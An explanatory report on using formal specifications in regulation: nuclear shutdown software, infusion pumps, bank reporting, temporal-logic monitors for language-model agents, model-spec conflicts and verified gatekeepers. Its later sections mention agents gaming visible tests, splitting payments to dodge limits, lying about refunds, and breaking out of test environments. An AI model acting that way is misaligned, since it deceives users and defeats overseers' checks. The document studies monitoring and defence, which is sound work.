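The model places the drone on a small grid and leaves open the probabilities that it loses its connection and that it regains it. The designer first assumes that the two are equal, which gives a success rate of at least about 93 per cent. If field tests then show that they differ, the designer returns to the first stage and recalculates with both. The regulator might approve the drone only where the chance of losing the connection is no more than 0.15. A suburb could meet that limit, while a city might need extra signal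 towers or a drone with a better radio. If the drone could land on roofs instead of the street, it could avoid the robot whatever the two probabilities were. But it might wait on a roof for a very long time, so the designer would have to add the drone's battery to the model.

The scheme could save time because designers would find some problems before building anything, when changes are easiest, and because the drone could start work in suburbs without waiting for approval in cities. But each return to an earlier stage adds a round, so approval for both settings may take just as long in total. Bakirtzis and colleagues have not tried the scheme with a regulator. They accept that formal methods don't provide a way to turn people's values and views of acceptable risk into a model, and that the law would have to recognise the stages.

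They compare the scheme to the way the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs, first for limited uses under careful oversight and later for wider ones. Unlike a drug, which stays the same compound from one trial to the next, a retrained drone may behave differently in a suburb where an earlier version passed. The designer can reuse the permitted settings and the formula for the new version, but has to collect the evidence again.

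### The Darlington shutdown software

The best-documented case of a regulator demanding a mathematical specification comes from the Darlington nuclear power station in Ontario. Each of its four reactors has two independent emergency shutdown systems. One drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. These systems were the first in Canada to leave the decision to shut down entirely to software.

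*An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993), which the Canadian nuclear regulator helped to fund, draws on interviews with people at the regulator and at the two companies responsible for a reactor's software. The companies, the utility Ontario Hydro and the reactor's developer Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had already written and tested the software when the regulator warned in March 1987 that it might hold up the licence. The regulator hired the computer scientist David Parnas, who found the software too hard to review and recommended a redesign. The companies refused, arguing that the code had a good record and that rewriting it could introduce new errors. In May 1989, the two sides agreed on a mathematical inspection instead.

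Three teams from the companies did most of the work. The first rewrote the requirements as tables, in a style that the regulator had specified. The second wrote tables for what each piece of code did, and the third compared the two sets. The tables were mathematical functions, not temporal logic. An invented one for a pressure limit might look like this:

| Pressure | Shutdown signal |
|---|---|
| Above 10 | On |
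| From 9 to 10 | Same as before |
| Below 9 | Off |

Every possible pressure must match exactly one row, so a reader or a program can check that no rows overlap and none are missing. English instructions to shut down "when pressure is high" and to reset "when it returns to normal" could easily leave out the middle row.

The companies then presented the results to the regulator. Its reviewer, Richard Taylor, needed one to two months to learn the style, much less time than the inspection took. He found the tables more laborious to write than English but much easier to follow, and he checked the companies' proofs by writing many of his own.

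### What the inspection cost and found

Craigen and colleagues estimate that the inspection took 35 person-years. The verification cost about C$4 million, a quarter of the roughly C$16 million spent on the shutdown computers. Problems with the software delayed the licence by at least two to three months and perhaps as much as a year, and each month cost the utility C$20 million in interest. Even a two-month delay therefore cost about ten times as much as the verification. However, the station's trouble with vibration and bearings also contributed to the delay.

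Bill Kelly, a retired engineer who worked on the verification, gives higher figures. His talk slides, *Parnas Tables*, put the cost of proving the software correct at more than $18 million, and he says elsewhere that the exercise cost "upwards of 30M$" with no increase in safety. He calculates the first figure as 60 × 60 × 52 × 100, apparently for 60 people working 60 hours a week for a year at $100 an hour. Craigen and colleagues report a peak of 25 to 30 people, so the first figure is probably too high, although Kelly may have counted work that they left out.

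Participants also disagree about what the inspection found. Parnas told Craigen and colleagues that it uncovered a major error, caused by ambiguous documentation, that earlier tests and reviews had missed. The companies said that no safety-related problem had been found, and Taylor said the discrepancies were not critical to safety. A separate analysis, which traced how the software could contribute to an accident, found no error that could cause one but led to 42 changes. Kelly complains that the inspection concentrated on whether the code met its requirements and neglected whether the requirements met their purpose. He also says it ignored timing and the program that translated the code for the computer.

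Disagreement over the evidence seems to have taken longer than the formal work. The full-power licence came in February 1990, 35 months after the regulator's warning, and the first 26 of those months passed before the two sides agreed on how to inspect the software. The inspection ran from August 1989 to February 1990. The companies concluded that they needed an agreed standard in advance and that the regulator shouldn't change the licensing rules during design. An early specification might have prevented much of the dispute, but nobody can tell from one station how many months it would have saved.

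The manual method was also badly suited to software that changes. Kelly estimates that the tables for his sample of only 34 executable lines of code would fill 21 pages. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum write in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (2011) that the first licence allowed no changes to the shutdown systems, because the regulator thought it would be hard to judge a change without repeating the whole verification. The regulator accepted the software for the time being but required the utility to redesign it.

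### Tables as part of the redesign

During the 1990s, the companies wrote new software with tables from the start, and the regulator followed the work as the companies developed the procedures. Wassyng and colleagues say that nuclear engineers found it relatively easy to read the requirements and judge whether the specified behaviour was right. Their account comes partly from people who worked on the project, and they don't report a test of the engineers' understanding. But a table sets out its cases one by one, which may make it easier to read than the nested formulas in the MIT experiments.

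In the redesign described in *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems* (Lawford and Wassyng, 2012), a program turned the requirements and design documents into statements for a theorem prover. Whenever someone changed a document, engineers could rerun the proofs overnight and see from the failures which parts the change had affected. The prover handled about 70 per cent of the more than 200 blocks in the two designs, and people argued the rest by hand, including those that involved timing.

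The companies could not take full advantage of this speed because an undetected fault in the tools might have hidden a design error, so people repeated all of the tools' work by hand. Lawford and Wassyng suggest using two different tools for each proof in future, so that neither has to be trusted alone. They also warn that proofs don't replace tests, because a proof covers only a model of the system.

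Some savings came from planning for change. The designers listed the changes they thought likely and confined each to one part of the software. They also verified many constants over a range of values. If they had verified a limit for every value from 8 to 12, for example, an engineer could later move it from 10 to 11 without a new proof. The regulator, which had agreed to the process beforehand, checked only a sample of the work. Because it chose the sample after the work was finished, the developers couldn't prepare that part with special care.

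Wassyng and colleagues say that agreeing on the process made certification more predictable. Neither account gives the redesign's total cost or duration, so we can't compare how long the two versions took. The second version also benefited from what both sides had learned from the first.

### Applying the Darlington method to learned systems

The Darlington proofs worked because engineers could match each block of the design with a part of the requirements. A neural network has no such blocks. Its behaviour depends on many numerical weights, and retraining can change all of them at once, so a failed check doesn't show which part needs correcting. A designer also can't confine a change in braking to one part of the network.

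The work involved in mathematical inspection also limits where it can be used. In *Inspection of Safety Critical Software*, Asmis, who had been responsible for the regulator's acceptance of such software, explains that the regulator demanded mathematical inspection because tests of software are "purely anecdotal". A program that works for two similar inputs may still fail for values between them. Yet he considers the method too intensive even for the software that controls the same reactors in normal operation. A driving system is much larger than the shutdown software and far harder to specify.

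Rerunning the checks automatically is more useful. A regulator can apply the same formulas to every new version of a racing car in a night, provided that the designer supplies fresh traces. The shared formulas may save a lot of time if a simulator can produce thousands of runs overnight, but if the traces have to come from real roads, the driving will take much longer than the checking.

Regulators and designers could also agree in advance on a range for a rule's limits, as the nuclear engineers did with their constants. If a car had been tested against every speed limit from 80 to 90 kph, they would not need a new agreement each time the limit moved within that range. They could not do the same for the network's weights, because a small change to the weights doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour.

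### Generic models for infusion pumps

The FDA's work on infusion pumps takes reuse further, with one specification for a whole class of devices. These pumps deliver drugs or nutrients to patients at a controlled rate. Manufacturers carried out 87 recalls of them from 2005 to 2009, according to a 2012 University of Pennsylvania poster that cites the FDA.

FDA researchers proposed a generic infusion pump model that would describe the hazards common to all infusion pumps, whatever their hardware or features. They developed it with the University of Pennsylvania and the Fraunhofer Center for Experimental Software Engineering. Two of the FDA researchers, Jetley and Jones, argued in *Formal Methods Based Development of a PCA Infusion Pump Reference Model* that medical software needed a review process to establish that it met all its requirements. According to the FDA's *Infusion Pump Software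 Safety Research*, the aim is to produce a set of models and reference specifications that manufacturers can use or adapt to check their own pumps.

The project used both ordinary language and formal models. *Generic Infusion Pump Hazard Analysis and Safety Requirements Version 1.0* (2009) contains the informal requirements behind a generic model, which its developers planned to use to generate tests for real pumps. The FDA also released a model of a pump that lets patients give themselves pain relief. A rule for such a pump might be that it must not deliver a second dose within ten minutes of the first:

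G (dose → no further dose for 10 minutes)

In *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software*, Kim, Ayoub and colleagues, a team from the university and the FDA, describe using this model to build pump software. They translated it into timed automata, which are diagrams of a system's possible states with clocks that control when the system can move between them. They checked the model's safety properties before producing the code. A nurse or a hospital's safety officer could discuss the informal requirements but would need some training in formal methods to read the automata.

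The regulator's researchers helped write the text, and any manufacturer could start from it instead of writing its own from scratch. If drafting took 16 weeks and ten manufacturers used the result, each one's share would be less than two weeks. But each would also have to add the features of its own pump and show that its software matched the model. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Generic Infusion Pump (GIP)* says that the material is for academic research and comes with no claim that it is complete or correct. A manufacturer that uses it still has to verify and validate its product under the regulations. Meeting the generic specification doesn't amount to approval, and the project's published descriptions don't show that it made approval faster.

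The list of hazards should transfer well to learned systems. An overdose is dangerous whether a programmer wrote the pump's software or a network learned when to release the drug, so the rule on repeated doses would still apply after each retraining. The automata would be less useful, because they describe how a particular kind of program moves between states, and a network may not follow them. A manufacturer could instead let the network recommend a dose and have a small conventional program enforce the limit. The proof about that program would remain valid when the network changed, as long as the program and its connection to the pump stayed the same.

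### Digital regulatory reporting

Banks face a similar problem. They have to send regulators data about their loans and trades, and each bank turns the written rules into its own software, so banks can interpret the same rule differently. For example, if a rule asks for the date of a trade without naming a time zone, two banks could in good faith report different dates for the same trade, because 9 p.m. on Monday in New York is already Tuesday in London.

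Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England explored a remedy called digital regulatory reporting. At an event in November 2017, regulators, banks and technology firms tried turning a reporting rule into code that could run on a bank's records. Pilots with banks followed in 2018 and 2019. Regulators and firms worked on the code together, which comes closer to joint drafting than the Darlington tables or the pump models do. They also had to agree on what the data meant, since the code produces consistent results across banks only if they define terms such as "loan" and "trade date" the same way.

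The derivatives industry later took up the idea through its trade association, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association. Member firms agree on how to read a reporting rule, and the association publishes their reading as code that works with a common format for describing trades. The first version covered American rules that took effect in December 2022, and the association has since added other countries' rules, including Britain's. Here the regulated firms write the formal text, but the regulator's own rule remains binding, so a firm can't excuse a wrong report by pointing out that its competitors used the same code.

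A firm that adopts the code doesn't have to interpret each rule alone, but it still has to convert its records into the common format and test the result. When a rule changes, the firms can share the work of revising the code, much as pump manufacturers could share a hazard analysis. Lawyers who can't read the code need programmers or examples of completed reports to judge whether the code follows the rule.

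Correcting trade-reporting software is simpler than refining a learned system. If a report has the wrong date, a programmer can fix the faulty line of code, which corrects the date for every similar trade. A designer who finds that a car brakes too late has to retrain the driving system and then check for new faults elsewhere. Common definitions would still help with testing. If carmakers and their regulator agreed on one format for recording speed, distance and road surface, a single checking program could read traces from every make of car and every retrained version.

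## Whether the approach extends to language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task in many steps, reading documents, writing messages and operating other software. A car's trace contains its speed as a number, but the trace of an agent that handles a company's payments is mostly text, which someone has to interpret to decide what happened.

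Suppose a regulator and a designer agree that the agent must not make a payment until it has obtained authorisation. The agent asks a manager, who replies, "Looks fine to me, but run it past finance." The agent then pays. The designer counts the reply as authorisation and the regulator doesn't, so they label the same step differently even though they agree on the formula.

Agents are also unpredictable. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes temporal logic as the dominant language for specifying what agents should do, but warns that their randomness breaks assumptions behind the classical methods. Given the same request, an agent may obtain authorisation one day and skip it the next, so a regulator has to estimate how often it breaks a rule.

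### Labelling events and updating the rule

Alamdari and colleagues use a language model to read each step of the log and label which facts are true. A conventional program, the monitor, then checks these labels against an LTL formula. After each step, it rewrites the formula to cover only what the rest of the log must satisfy, a technique called progression. "Always P" becomes "P now, and always P from the next step". "Eventually P" is satisfied if P is true now, and otherwise carries over unchanged.

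Take the earlier rule that every invoice must eventually be paid:

□(invoice received → ◇ invoice paid)

| Step | What the log shows | Label | What remains to be satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A supplier emails invoice 1 | Received | A payment, and the rule for later invoices |
| 2 | The agent asks a manager to approve it | None | A payment, and the rule for later invoices |
| 3 | The agent pays invoice 1 | Paid | The rule for later invoices |
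| 4 | The supplier emails invoice 2 | Received | A payment, and the rule for later invoices |
| 5 | The agent files the email | None | A payment, and the rule for later invoices |

The log ends with invoice 2 unpaid, which is not yet a violation. The monitor can never give a final verdict on this rule because, however long the log is, the agent could still go on to pay every invoice or leave one unpaid forever. An auditor can still see from the last row that a payment is outstanding.

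A deadline makes a violation possible. If the agent has to pay within three steps and doesn't, the formula becomes false and no later payment can make it true. But linear temporal logic (LTL) counts steps, and an agent's step may last a second or a week. For a deadline of 30 days, either the labels have to record that 30 days have passed, or the designer and regulator need a logic with clock times, such as signal temporal logic (STL).

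The label "paid" also doesn't identify an invoice, so if both invoices were outstanding, a single payment would satisfy the formula for both. The regulator and designer could use a separate label for each invoice, but the labelling model would then have to match every payment to the right invoice.

The monitor also records the steps that changed the formula, so a designer can see which rule the agent broke and where. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a verdict of "violated" or "satisfied" is always correct if the labels are perfect.

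### Comparison with language models as judges

A simpler method is to give a language model the whole log and the rules in English and ask it to find the violations. Alamdari and colleagues compared the two methods on logs from three simulated tasks: planning truck deliveries under 27 rules, cooking a meal under four, and measuring temperatures under five. One rule was to deliver package 2 before package 1. Another was to take the knife only if the agent would use it within the next four steps.

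Each method was scored over 40 runs on both missed violations and false alarms. The monitor that used a language model as its labeller scored highest, and even with small labelling models it did better than the largest models acting as judges. Giving the judges the correct labels for every step did not reliably improve their scores, so their main difficulty seems to have been tracking order and timing rather than recognising individual events.

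However, the comparison favoured the monitor because the answer key was the same monitor's output when given perfect labels. A judge that interpreted an English rule differently from the formula lost marks even if its interpretation was reasonable. The test is fair for a regulator who has already made the formula binding, but it doesn't show that the monitor's verdicts are closer than the judge's to what people meant by the rule.

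A second experiment tested the judges alone on invented logs of random events, such as a red oval appearing beside a deer. Under the simplest rule, they had to say whether one event occurred and another followed later. Alamdari and colleagues varied the gap between the two from one step to 1,000. Smaller models began to make more mistakes at a gap of about ten steps and eventually did little better than guessing. The strongest models remained accurate on this rule but declined in the same way on a more complicated one with 16 possible sequences of events.

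Accuracy also fell as the number of rules rose from one to 20, again for smaller models on simple rules and for the strongest models on complicated ones. Rewriting a rule in more precise English, or adding its LTL formula, did not reliably improve accuracy. Siu and colleagues found a similar result with people, who scored no better on indented text than on raw formulas.

The models Alamdari and colleagues list date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may handle longer logs. The judges also had no outside tools for this test. A model that could write and run its own checking program might avoid the problem, but that program would itself be a monitor.

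### When the labels are wrong

Alamdari and colleagues call language models "highly effective" labellers. Their accuracy depended heavily on the task:

| Labelling model | Truck deliveries | Cooking | Measuring temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 87% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 99% | 99% |

On truck deliveries, every model got more than a fifth of the labels wrong, and a larger model was no better than a small one. The labelling instructions focus on the current action, but some facts, such as whether a loading area is free, depend on earlier actions. If this causes the errors, the designer would need to show the labelling model more of the history rather than switch to a stronger model.

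High accuracy can also be misleading when an event is rare. If an agent makes a payment in one step out of 50, a labeller that never reports a payment is right 98 per cent of the time but useless for checking the invoice rule. Even a labeller that is 99 per cent accurate at each step, with independent errors, has about a 37 per cent chance of labelling 100 steps without a mistake.

The effect of a labelling error depends on the rule. If the labeller mistakes "I will pay this tomorrow" for a payment, the monitor removes the obligation and no longer checks whether the payment is made. If the labeller marks a harmless message as forbidden, the monitor records a violation, and under the basic method that verdict is permanent. Alamdari and colleagues therefore also offer a version that restarts the rule after each verdict, so that an auditor can count violations.

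False alarms could easily outnumber real violations. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 payments, ten of them unauthorised, and the labeller is wrong about authorisation 1 per cent of the time. The monitor would flag about 110 payments, and about 100 of those would be authorised. Staff could check 110 payments by hand, but the regulator couldn't treat each flag as proof of a breach.

Better labellers would reduce such mistakes but wouldn't settle the dispute over the manager's reply, because both readings are defensible. The two sides would have to define "authorised" and give examples, just as they specify a following distance in numbers. In the cooking task, Alamdari and colleagues had a rule against leaving the kitchen and had to add that every "go" action counts as leaving.

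Another solution is to design the agent so that identifying important events doesn't require interpretation. If the manager has to press an approval button, the payment software can record who approved which invoice and when. The regulator then needs to trust that record, but nobody has to interpret an email.

Alamdari and colleagues also acknowledge that it may be hard to list every fact that needs a label or to write a formula for a vague rule, and that monitoring can't detect every kind of failure. They warn that companies might trust the monitor too much and deploy unsafe systems, and that the choice of what to encode reflects whose interests come first.

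### Stepping in before a violation

A monitor can also act while the agent is working. At each step, Alamdari and colleagues sampled possible continuations and estimated the chance of a violation within the next three steps. If the risk was too high, they intervened in one of three ways:

- They generated five possible actions and chose the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- They added a reminder to the agent's instructions, describing what it still had to do to obey the rule.
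- They replaced the action with one from a copy of the model that had instructions only to follow the rules, not to finish the task.

The agents received the rules at every step and still sometimes broke them. For every model and every task, at least one intervention reduced the violation rate without significantly reducing task performance. An intervention may not help every agent, so a designer would need to test it on the agent it is meant for. Alamdari and colleagues also deliberately avoided models so capable that they rarely broke the rules, and a stronger agent would have less room to improve.

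A designer has to retrain a racing car to stop it from speeding, but can correct a language-model agent much faster by having the monitor remind it of the rule before its next action. The reminder doesn't change the underlying model, so the agent may start breaking the rule again if someone switches the monitor off.

### Requirements that suit formulas

Rules about order, deadlines and permissions translate well, especially when other software records the events. Alamdari and colleagues give the example of an agent that must not process a transaction above $10,000 without human authorisation. Payment systems already record amounts, approvals and times.

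Such rules can still have loopholes. An agent could move $15,000 without asking by making two payments of $7,500, each of which would satisfy the rule. The regulator could close this loophole with a limit on the daily total, another of Alamdari and colleagues' examples, but an agent could then spread the payments over two days.

A rule against harm is easy to write as a formula:

□(not harmful)

The formula adds almost nothing, because the labeller has to decide what counts as harm. If an agent tells a patient to stop taking a drug, the harm depends on the patient's condition and may appear weeks after the log ends. Even two doctors with all the facts could disagree about whether the advice caused harm.

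Deception is also hard to formalise because it depends on intent. An agent that says "I have sent the refund" when it hasn't may be lying or mistaken, and a regulator with only black-box access can't tell which from the transcript. The regulator could instead formalise a narrower rule that, after the payment software reports a failed refund, the agent must not tell the customer the refund succeeded unless a later attempt works. This would catch some false statements whatever the reason for them, but it wouldn't catch an agent that misled the customer with carefully chosen true statements.

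### The behaviour documents that developers publish

Developers mostly use ordinary language to describe how their models should behave. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec and Anthropic publishes Claude's Constitution, and both companies revise their documents. A regulator can read them but has no say in what they mean or when they change.

In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) divided the Model Spec into 405 rules and looked for pairs that a model couldn't obey together. They decided against translating the rules into logic, because formal languages tend to lose the differences between "may", "must" and "should". In LTL, for example, permission to refuse a request rules nothing out, so a monitor has nothing to check, but in the Model Spec that permission could be an exception to another rule. Deontic logic can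 express permissions, but someone would still have to translate all 405 rules correctly.

The Model Spec ranks its sections in five levels of authority, much like the ranked groups in Censi and colleagues' rulebooks. If two rules from different levels conflict, the higher one takes precedence. The 405 rules make 81,810 pairs, and the ranking settles any conflict in about two-thirds of them. In the other 27,589 pairs, both rules have the same rank.

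Xie and colleagues grouped related rules of equal rank and used a language model to find conflicts. For each conflict, the model had to describe a situation in which both rules applied and explain why no response could satisfy both. It produced 13 candidate conflicts, and the researchers confirmed five by hand. OpenAI's staff responded positively and began discussing them. The method cost only $11.12 per confirmed conflict, but nobody knows how many conflicts it missed.

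In one of the five, a user asks the model to add comments to some code and reply with only the code, which contains a syntax error. One rule forbids changes the user didn't ask for, and another states that code "should typically" run. Because of the word "typically", leaving the error in could count as an exception to the second rule. Whether the rules conflict depends on how much weight the reader gives that word.

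Other researchers have looked for problems in models' behaviour rather than in the text of specifications. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested 12 leading models on more than 300,000 situations that required choosing between values. Where the models disagreed most, violations of the specification were five to 13 times as common. The researchers attribute this partly to contradictions and ambiguities in the specifications. *Mind the Gap* (2026) makes a related point about training, that the people and algorithms ranking a model's answers have to use their own discretion when principles conflict.

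Disagreement between models is only indirect evidence of a fault in the text. Xie and colleagues point out that models may differ because of their training, and that if every model resolves a contradiction the same way, they will not disagree. They also say that outsiders don't know which version of a specification a developer used to train a given model. A regulator who found a breach might therefore be unable to tell whether the model had failed to learn the rule or had learned an older version of it.

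*SpecEval* (2025) tests whether models follow the published documents. For OpenAI's document, it used 920 test inputs based on 46 statements and scored 16 models from six developers by averaging the verdicts of three judges. Averaging makes models easy to compare but hides the cases on which the judges disagreed. A regulator should look at those cases first, because they may show where the document has more than one reasonable reading.

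### Guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious proposal would let an AI system act only after a program had verified its plan. David Dalrymple and colleagues named this approach "guaranteed safe AI" in 2024. Miyazono's *Formally Scalable AI Oversight Through Specifications* describes it as a design in which AI systems produce intermediate outputs that others can verify.

The approach needs an explicit safety specification and a mathematical model of the world in which the system will act. The AI system proposes a controller, such as one for a power grid, and a proof that the controller meets the specification in that model. A small, trusted program checks the proof, and a "gatekeeper" blocks any controller whose proof fails. For a power grid, the specification could limit the probability of a blackout relative to what it would be if the system did nothing.

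A valid proof covers every situation in the model, not only those someone tested. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says this makes the check much harder for an AI system to cheat. For example, the agent that stored the answers to a compiler's visible tests could not have proved that its table of answers worked for every program.

But the proof doesn't cover situations that the mathematical model leaves out. Engineers have good equations for a power grid, but to prove that an agent's emails would not mislead anyone, they would need a mathematical model of how people read emails, which nobody has. The approach therefore looks more promising for controllers and ordinary software than for agents that deal with people.

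The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has backed the idea with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. In November 2025, ARIA stopped the part that would have trained specialised AI systems, because general models were improving faster than it had expected. It moved that part's £18 million to software tools for writing specifications and checking proofs. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, it also dropped a planned second phase of work on physical systems and shifted the programme's main focus to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists further funding for cybersecurity teams.

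The programme originally hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified gatekeepers. Its new director, Nora Ammann, writes in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), that timely international agreement on this has become less likely.

Ammann also expects that as AI systems write more of the proofs, trust will depend mostly on the specifications and their assumptions, which people will have to check carefully. Participants in the MIT experiments were poor at this kind of checking. The programme funds tools to point out edge cases and hidden assumptions, and research into how the people affected should choose acceptable levels of risk. Ammann adds that a regulator would need good reason to believe that a company's proof was about the system the company actually uses.

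According to Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, Dalrymple himself told The Guardian in January 2026 that people can't assume advanced AI systems are reliable and that, given the economic pressure, the science needed to make them reliable is unlikely to arrive in time. He recommended controlling and limiting the damage as the next best option. Supporters can point to better results with ordinary software. Ammann cites a US military research programme in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter.

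### Use by regulators in late 2026

No regulator or outside auditor of frontier models appears to share formal specifications with a developer, but auditors don't publish all their methods, and some may use formulas privately. The four claims that Apollo Research planned to test at OpenAI were written in ordinary language, and most concerned covert behaviour, which is hard to label.

Britain would have to define acceptable harms and risk thresholds before a formal specification could include them. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists the absence of such definitions among ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety, along with the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims. The country's AI Security Institute tests models, but it isn't a regulator and depends on developers'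 voluntary cooperation. Auditors would need access to a system or its logs to check whether it meets a specification.

Some of the incidents that worry the committee would nevertheless suit a formula. It reports that AI agents have broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. A regulator and a developer could agree that an agent must never contact an address outside an approved list:

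□(connection → approved address)

The network's records could supply the labels, so nobody would have to interpret what the agent wrote. The records would have to be inaccessible to the agent and cover every route out of the test environment. An approved address could still forward messages to a forbidden one, so designers and regulators would have to review the list of approved addresses as well as the formula.
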